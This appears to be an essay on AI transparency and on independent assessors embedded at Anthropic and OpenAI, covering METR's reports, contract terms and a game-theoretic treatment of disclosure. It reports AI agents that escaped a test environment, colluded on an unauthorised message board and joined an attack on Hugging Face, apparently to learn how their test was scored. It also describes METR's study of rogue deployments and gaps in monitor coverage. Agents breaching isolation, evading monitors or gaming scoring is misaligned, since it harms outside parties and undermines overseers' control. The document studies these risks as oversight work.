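But OpenAI also gave some answers on the form that reveal little. In the field for the most relevant domain names it crawled, OpenAI lists types of site, such as academic repositories and legal resources. For the quantity of text, it ticked the highest bracket, more than 10 trillion tokens, which would also include IBM's small Granite model, trained on 12 trillion. OpenAI gives March 2013 as the approximate start of the period in which it collected crawled data, more than two years before the company was founded. It does not explain this date in the summary.

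### The case against publishing everything

The strongest reasons for secrecy apply more to some kinds of information than to others. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) started from the position that everyone should be able to see the data, the model and how an organisation uses it, and then tested that position against four objections.

The first is privacy. If anyone could inspect a training dataset, people could copy the personal details in it and use them for other purposes. De Laat would therefore let individuals see their own entries and give the full data only to oversight bodies.

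The second is that publication can have perverse effects, above all by helping tax evaders and others to game the system. De Laat notes that evasion takes effort or money and that people cannot change some of the characteristics a model uses. Developers can also build models that adapt to evasion, but early results from spam filters showed only a modest benefit. Publication can also stigmatise people. If the public learned that a model treated membership of an ethnic group as a warning sign, prejudice against the whole group might grow.

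The third objection is competitive loss. De Laat observes that companies can prosper while sharing their software openly, but that few are willing to try. As a compromise, he proposes inspection by oversight bodies bound to secrecy. The fourth objection is that publishing a model achieves little if even experts cannot interpret it. He therefore favours interpretable models, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

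De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should get full disclosure, and that people affected by a decision should get an explanation of it. This works only where an oversight body exists and has the power and skill to examine what it receives. Where there is none, nobody outside the company gets full disclosure.

Another objection to publishing information about models, which arose with chatbots and image generators, is that it helps people misuse them. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) discusses model cards that describe safeguards against generating child sexual abuse material. These cards help responsible users find a model with good safeguards, but they also help offenders find one without any.

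These objections justify withholding raw personal data and the weak points of a safeguard, but not most of the information the Index covers. A company can list its data sources without exposing anyone's medical records, and disclosing its water use does not help anyone evade a safeguard. Companies have given very general reasons for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, stating that the information was proprietary.

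Google gave more specific reasons. It warned that details of its training data could help someone poison that data, for example by planting harmful material where the company would collect it. It also argued that competitors could work out its methods if they knew the model's size and architecture together with the computing power used to train it and a summary of its training data.

This second argument is plausible, but it concerns details published in combination. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks companies to start by publishing only the computing power used to train each model, now that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken in favour of openness. The Index accepts a figure rounded to one significant digit, which would reveal little by itself.

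A precise figure also allows outsiders to check a company's arithmetic. IBM reports that it trained one Granite model for 832,102 chip-hours at 6.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations per chip-hour. Multiplying the two gives about 5.66 × 10²³ calculations, which matches the total IBM published. IBM risks less than Google by disclosing this, though, because the model is small and rivals would learn little from the figure.

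### Why a high score does not mean a safe model

A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not what it discloses is good. For example, IBM published a score of 0.81 for avoiding leaks of personal information, on a scale where higher is better, but it would have earned the same point for a much worse score.

IBM also earned five points by stating that it had not trained on customers' data (two points) or used data newly created by people (three points). It earned another point partly by stating that a contract barred it from revealing how it paid one supplier. These answers are informative, but they are not evidence that the model behaves well.

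All indicators count equally, so a company gains as much from disclosing its water use as from publishing risk tests. Only five indicators are listed under risks and five under safeguards built into the model, so a company could fail all ten and still score 90 out of 100.

The scorers judge whether an answer is specific enough, but they cannot inspect the company to check whether it is true. A company could score well with detailed but false answers until someone with access to its records exposed them.

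A company can score highly even if no one understands its model. IBM has published the weights of its 8-billion-weight Granite model, named many of its data sources and estimated its cost at $10 million. An outsider with all of this still cannot predict from the weights what the model will do with an unfamiliar request. Midjourney's score of 14 means that outsiders have little published evidence about whether its image generator is dangerous.

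## Independent assessors working inside AI companies

Because embedded assessors have access to a company's internal systems and staff, they can compare what the company publishes with what it knows. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had also read the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

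The public statement was not false, but someone with only the public report could not have known how close the figure was to the threshold.

### From contract to publication

Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already have inspectors on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, works out what the same practice would involve at an AI company. It poses seven design questions: what assessors may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms they work under, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns.

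The company and the assessors answer these questions in a contract before the work starts. The assessors then receive relevant documents, permission to talk to staff and accounts on the company's systems, all of which they need. Suppose a company claims that its monitors review 99 per cent of what its AI agents do internally. An embedded assessor can take a list of agent sessions from the computers that ran them, pick 500 at random and look each one up in the monitoring records. If 40 are missing, the monitors cover about 92 per cent. An engineer may then explain that the missing sessions came from a team whose machines nobody had connected to the monitors.

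Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that a company which refuses a request explain why. Under their proposal, the company would read the draft before publication and could ask the assessors to remove sensitive details. This right would be narrow, so the company couldn't remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and the assessors would state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. The company would then publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. Serious concerns it leaves unresolved would go to its board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to a government agency.

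Companies take some risk in letting independent assessors work inside them. Assessors may come across trade secrets by accident or uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits, and they take up staff time. A company can keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off site and require a cooling-off period after they leave.

METR ran the first trial in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

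### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examines whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed the procedure to be repeated at intervals, regardless of release schedules.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied private information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its capabilities were advancing.
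2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its private facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment but had no right to approve it.

METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

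The lack of a company veto was an improvement on earlier agreements, but a month later METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR also let any company leave the exercise silently until that company approved the release of its private information. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had left, the public would have seen a report on four companies and not known about the others. Nothing indicates that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out. A company with bad results has the most reason to leave, so a silent exit could make the industry look safer than it is.

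METR acknowledges that needing the companies' goodwill affected its report. It says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without notice. METR stands by those conclusions, but the report lacks the comparisons a regulator would want when deciding which company to inspect first.

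### Reading the logs after an incident

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI in July and August 2026, shows what outsiders can learn from internal logs. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to find out how their test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Hugging Face could study the traces on its own systems, but would have had trouble working out from them how many agents took part or why.

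The investigators could not test their explanations by experiment because they had no access to the model. Charnock and colleagues add that they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data and handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They argue that the next investigation would go faster if access were arranged in advance with assessors who already know the company's systems.

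### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and usually agreed that the danger is low, but it often disagreed with the argument for that conclusion.

For its review of the sabotage report in March 2026, METR read the unredacted original and judged whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were sound. METR later listed the material, which included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

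That later document concerns another of Anthropic's claims, that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic based this claim partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim based on the original report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in the key fields. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

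On 20 October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It attributed less of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

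This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. A company that relies on its models' limited ability to keep risk low needs evidence about safeguards before the models outgrow that limit, and METR did not think Anthropic had such evidence. Through private access, METR also saw examples withheld from the public report, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

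METR published two more documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

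Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question where competent people might disagree.

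Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned against this outcome six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that readers must trust assessors not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust them on difficult scientific questions. If assessors publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous assessor from a friendly one, and companies can hire the friendly one. Public evidence also lets competitors copy safety practices that work, which they can rarely learn from each other privately. METR's Hugging Face report came closer to this ideal by including an appendix on methods, though METR did not release the prompts it gave its AI agents.

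When a company has good reason to keep evidence secret, a second assessor with the same access could at least judge that evidence independently and publish its own verdict.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that their access is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

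On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The most detailed public accounts of the terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
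|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models, and its safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Assessors | Six | Six | Transluce staff approved by OpenAI |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and saved versions, training data, monitoring records, researchers | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts |
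| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of any non-public information |
| Staff conversations | Anthropic expects embedded assessors to speak directly to employees | Publishable only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently | OpenAI's general protocols include attestation |
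| Describing limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether its findings depended on it | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations | Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, are of a different kind. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, and also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of its findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems fair.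 The work may still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little to rely on.

Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if it finds evidence in the company's records or OpenAI formally confirms the claim. Suppose an engineer says that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo can't find the gap in the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the assessment's conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks, which may be wrong. It also lets the company control whether Apollo can publish claims about anything that left no trace in the records, such as a manager's instruction to ignore an alarm. Asking OpenAI to confirm a claim could also reveal what an employee said and perhaps which employee said it, which might discourage people from speaking.

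Transluce has accepted a stricter limit on publication. Its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the contract bars them from publishing any results about such models. If the internal model deceived its users far more often than the released ones, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company would know. But much of the case for putting assessors inside companies concerns risks from models that nobody outside can use, and the public will learn nothing about those models from this pilot.

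Transluce is ordinarily more open. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* says that Transluce will generally publish a security flaw in a public system within 60 days of telling the developer. The policy makes an exception for binding agreements that give Transluce special access, so Transluce can be less free to publish when it has deeper access.

### How the terms compare with proposed standards

On 18 September, before either company had announced its terms with these assessors, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask for independent assessors, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as highly privileged employees. Some signatories lead organisations, including Transluce, that stand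 to gain from such work.

Anthropic comes closest on access, at least for METR. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the public depends on METR alone for the deepest questions. OpenAI has a wider variety of evaluators, four organisations with different skills, but has promised none of them the range of access METR has at Anthropic. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

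The letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have both negotiated wider rights. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and Transluce's contract with OpenAI uses similar language. If an internal memo showed a manager dismissing a safety warning and contained no trade secrets or personal data, an assessor could quote it under the letter's terms, but these wider rights would let the company remove it. The assessor's right to say that something important is missing limits the damage, because a company that redacts too much will look as if it has something to hide.

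Independence depends partly on who pays. OpenAI gives Transluce computing power, equipment and workspace for the pilot, but no money. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help it survive the loss of any one company's cooperation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, will pay its assessor, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. The letter forbids payment that depends on the findings, and nobody has alleged that here. But a firm that expects years of fees from a client still has a reason to be agreeable.

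GovAI's recommendations reveal gaps in these arrangements that the letter does not. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a company's models and safeguards change so often. Anthropic's ongoing arrangement fits this better than OpenAI's pilots. Transluce's six-week pilot will end in January, and a change to OpenAI's tests in February would make part of the report outdated. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

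The paper also recommends that assessors cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the alignment of models, and the security controls and permissions that restrict what agents can do. OpenAI's four agreements deal mainly with alignment and monitoring. None is mainly about whether agents can bypass their restrictions, which is surprising so soon after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

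Both proposals also call for assessors to have a way to reach people with power over the company. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. This is a useful safeguard because the staff who want a passage removed will not always make the final decision.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

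On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It says that it gives assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment's needs, and that it is meeting its commitments under the White House accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government. Mowshowitz thinks that may well be true, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from that promise.

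Judging by the published terms, the critics are right about the current arrangement. An employee doing a risk assessment would not have to stop after six weeks or ask the company to attest to what a colleague said. OpenAI's defence depends on what follows the first phase. A pilot is a reasonable way to find problems with security and confidentiality, and Apollo Research and Transluce can tell the public how the restrictions affected their work. If OpenAI keeps the same restrictions afterwards, the pilots will be hard to describe as steps towards the access that Altman promised.

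### Guests without authority

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

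The social ties are a weakness, but METR's record suggests they have not made it lenient. METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold, and that Anthropic's monitoring looked worse from the inside. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic granted METR's access and can withdraw it, whereas a bank cannot end its supervisor's access, which comes from the law.

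It is also unclear what standard assessors should judge a company by. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and assessors try to verify or refute them. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. A single attempt in the logs would refute that claim, but finding none would prove little if the logs were incomplete or the search was poor. Cotra doubts that companies' claims are precise enough yet for such checks, and thinks assessors should first gather evidence on the important questions, whether or not a company has made claims about them. The two approaches can support each other, because clear claims make it harder for a company to change its position after a bad result, and open investigation can find problems the company had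 not thought to make claims about.

Neither approach requires a company to act on the assessors' findings. If METR concluded that an internal model was too dangerous to keep running, it could tell Anthropic and, subject to redactions, the public, but it could not order Anthropic to switch the model off. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved cases to go to a government body. That would help only if the body had the power to intervene and enough expertise to judge the findings.

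## Why no single company can solve the problem alone

An AI company could publish its records, give assessors generous access and act on everything they found, and still be unable to solve part of the problem, for several separate reasons.

Every leading developer trains large neural networks in broadly the same way, so they all have models whose workings they can't explain. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", and that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. A company can't disclose an explanation it doesn't have, and its competitors don't have one either. Even perfect cooperation between the companies wouldn't change this, although it might help them find an explanation sooner.

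A company that chose a more readable design might lose ground to competitors that didn't. OpenAI's sparse models, for example, need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. Rumours can add to the competitive pressure. After The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, other developers had reason to suspect that a less readable design had given OpenAI an advantage. Mowshowitz thinks Pachocki hurried to reply partly to prevent a race to the bottom on monitorability.

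Disclosure also burdens the company that makes it, while part of the benefit goes to its rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies entering a market late can free-ride on the leading company's research.

Interpretability research has the same problem. Anthropic funded the work on natural language autoencoders and released the code, which any developer can now use. A company that considered only its own benefit would spend less on such research than the industry as a whole would want.

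Overseers also need reports they can compare. If one company reveals that its agents broke their instructions 40 times per million tasks, a regulator can't tell whether that is good or bad without figures from other companies, counted in the same way. If no other company publishes a figure, the honest company may be the only one to get bad headlines.

One company's accident can damage trust in all of them, including the careful ones. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shook confidence in the whole American nuclear industry, and that year the operators set up a joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect plants and spread good practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened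 across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Why the usual pressures are weak

Most industries have some version of these problems, and their products are still reasonably safe. Drug companies, for example, gain a great deal from reaching the market first, but they generally don't skip their trials. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, think the most plausible explanation is that failures cost companies more in established industries, where customers avoid unsafe products, courts award damages, and regulators impose standards.

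Pressure from customers and regulators might make AI systems more transparent, but opacity weakens that pressure. Customers can't easily judge how risky a system is, so they can't demand a lower price for a riskier one. Regulators have the same trouble, so their rules may be too strict or too lenient.

The harm often falls on people who aren't customers. When a court uses COMPAS, for example, the defendant suffers if the score is wrong. A large enough disaster could also cost more than any company or insurer could pay, which gives a company less reason to worry about the worst outcomes than about moderate ones.

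Competition can then make matters worse. Suppose one company cuts safety spending to develop faster. This improves its expected position in the race and worsens everybody else's, so the others cut safety spending too. The companies end up in about the same order as before, with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to.

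They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that it may not. Companies that enter a market later sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. If that is also true of AI, companies would have less reason to rush, though they might still want to keep their methods secret.

### A game with two companies

The argument concerns responsible development in general, but it also applies to disclosure. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to be open or secret. An open company loses 3 units (the scale is arbitrary), in staff time and in the advantage it gives its rival. Each company also gains 2 units from every disclosure, whether its own or its rival's, because both can learn from it and because it makes customers and insurers more willing to trust AI.

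| | B is open | B is secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A is open** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A is secret** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both companies are open, each gains 2 from its own disclosure and 2 from the other's, and loses 3, which leaves 1. But by staying secret, A gets 2 instead of 1 if B is open, and 0 instead of −1 if B is secret. Secrecy is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay secret and get 0, although both would prefer to be open and get 1 each.

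Adding more companies increases the waste without reducing the incentive for secrecy. With six companies, each would get 6 × 2 − 3 = 9 if all were open. A single company that switched to secrecy while the others stayed open would get 5 × 2 = 10, still a gain of only 1. But if all six switched, each would lose 9.

Penalizing secrecy or making disclosure less burdensome can change the outcome. The table shows A's result in each case.

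| What the companies do | Original game | Penalty of 1.5 for secrecy | Disclosure costs 1.5 instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A secret, B open | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A open, B secret | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both secret | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

With either change, A does better by being open whatever B does. The penalty must be more than 1, because a secretive company saves the cost of 3 and gives up only the 2 it would have gained from its own disclosure. This assumes that overseers always notice secrecy. If they noticed only one case in four, the penalty would have to be more than 4 to have the same effect on average. Secrecy is hard to notice when a company decides what goes into its own reports.

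The cost of disclosure has to fall below 2, the amount a company gains from its own disclosure. A standard form would save staff time, and a company that shows its records to an assessor bound by confidentiality reveals less to rivals. But confidential disclosure may also be worth less than 2 to each company, because competitors wouldn't see the reports and so couldn't learn from them.

### Five factors that help companies cooperate

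Askell and colleagues give a general rule for such games. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's cooperating. Then A should cooperate if

p · a + (1 − p) · b > p · c + (1 − p) · d

where a is A's result if both cooperate, b its result if only A does, c its result if only B does, and d its result if neither does. They derive five factors from this rule that make cooperation more likely, one for each letter.

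| Factor | Value in the disclosure game | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, A's estimate of the chance that B will be open | Assessors confirm that B discloses what it promised |
| Shared upside | a = 1 | Companies use a common format, so their reports are worth more together |
| Low exposure | b = −1 | Trade secrets go only to assessors, not to rivals |
| Low advantage | c = 2 | Large customers refuse to buy from secretive companies |
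| Shared downside | d = 0 | Secrecy everywhere leads to a loss of public trust |

A penalty for secrecy lowers c and d, and making disclosure less burdensome raises a and b. In the original game, trust makes no difference because the rule becomes 2p − 1 > 2p, which is never true. A should therefore stay secret even if it is certain that B will be open.

Trust starts to matter once the other values change. Suppose customers begin to favour open companies, so that a company that stays secret while its rival is open gets 0.5 instead of 2. The rule becomes 2p − 1 > 0.5p, so each company would prefer to be open when p, the probability it gives to the other being open, is more than two-thirds. An assessor's report from inside B could then change A's decision, even though it would not change the drawbacks or benefits of disclosure.

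Lowering d on its own can backfire. If secrecy by both companies made an accident likely enough that each got −2, A would prefer to be open if B were secret, but would still prefer secrecy if B were open. Each company would therefore hope that the other disclosed. Askell and colleagues note that in such games, more trust makes a company less inclined to cooperate.

Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which helps sustain openness. Suppose B will be open as long as A is, but will become secretive for good if A does. If A stays open, it gets 1 in every round. If it switches to secrecy, it gets 2 once and then 0. The totals are equal after two rounds, and openness is ahead from the third. This works only if B notices that A has changed and the game lasts long enough. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress in AI could make the situation more like a single round, with little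 time for retaliation.

Companies can cooperate only partially, break commitments unintentionally, or disagree about what they promised. In 2018 OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a rival had met those conditions, and therefore whether OpenAI had broken its commitment.

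### What the transparency scores imply

In 2025 IBM scored 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and xAI scored 14, which suggests that secrecy is not always the best choice for a company. Stanford HAI concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritize it, and less on industry-wide incentives. IBM was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, and it also gives outside parties such as auditors access to the data.

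A single company can therefore greatly reduce its own secrecy without waiting for others. This is consistent with the game, because companies can gain and lose different amounts from disclosure. IBM may well gain more than it loses, because its business customers want details and rivals would learn little from its small models. OpenAI and Google have far more valuable methods to protect, so the balance could be different for them.

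The results also show signs of common incentives. Companies generally scored poorly on training data and computing power, and Stanford HAI reports that ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact. We would expect the gaps to differ between companies if openness depended only on each company's priorities.

Overseers also cannot count on a company to stay transparent. Among the six companies that the Index has scored in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first over the same period.

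None of this makes a model's weights any easier to read, at IBM or anywhere else.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei has long argued that a company can use competition to improve its rivals' conduct. He gives his fullest account of this "race to the top" in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company adopts a responsible practice, shows that it is workable, and lets the competition for staff, customers and good publicity push others to adopt it. The phrase does not refer to building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

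Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers or the media sometimes apply similar pressure. Rivals can also adopt safety methods once Anthropic has published them.

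In the disclosure game, this rewards a company for being more open than its rival. Suppose that when only one company is open, recruits worth 1.5 move to it from the secret one. The open company's result rises from −1 to 0.5, and the secret company's falls from 2 to 0.5. Openness is now the better choice whatever the other company does. It remains the better choice once both are open, because a company that returned to secrecy would start losing staff.

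The mechanism is plausible and doesn't need a regulator, but it can only reward what candidates and customers can see. They can easily find out whether a company has admitted assessors, but it is much harder to find out whether the company redacted their most important finding. A rival that wants to stop losing recruits might therefore copy the visible part of a practice and leave out the part that makes it useful.

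Amodei admits to a tension in his approach. A company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. He is hardly a neutral judge of that record, and he is also the source of the story about recruits. The events of autumn 2026 are a better test because other people recorded them as they happened.

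### The pledges of September 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. Pachocki signed, as did Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

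On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, but that broader measures were required. He wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become widely mandated standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

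The essay also contains an unusually frank example of a collective action problem. Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier, but he stresses that he doesn't think the research community should collectively choose a great acceleration, at least in the short term. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported on the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. Pachocki's position isn't hypocritical if OpenAI would lose its influence by slowing down alone. But it is what one would expect to hear from a company in the original game, which would prefer that everyone cooperate but doesn't cooperate itself in the meantime.

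In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. In the game, this means choosing to be open without knowing what the other side will choose.

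Altman and Elon Musk both backed the call to slow down that day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Altman also made his own pledge to give evaluators employee-like access. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

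A company can endorse a slower pace without changing what it does, so the companies' later actions are more informative. By early December, METR staff were working inside Anthropic on a continuing basis. OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors, on terms narrower than Altman's pledge. Google had let METR test its internal models in the spring, before any of the pledges. Google and xAI, Musk's company, both signed the accord, but that doesn't show whether either has since given assessors the kind of access Amodei proposed.

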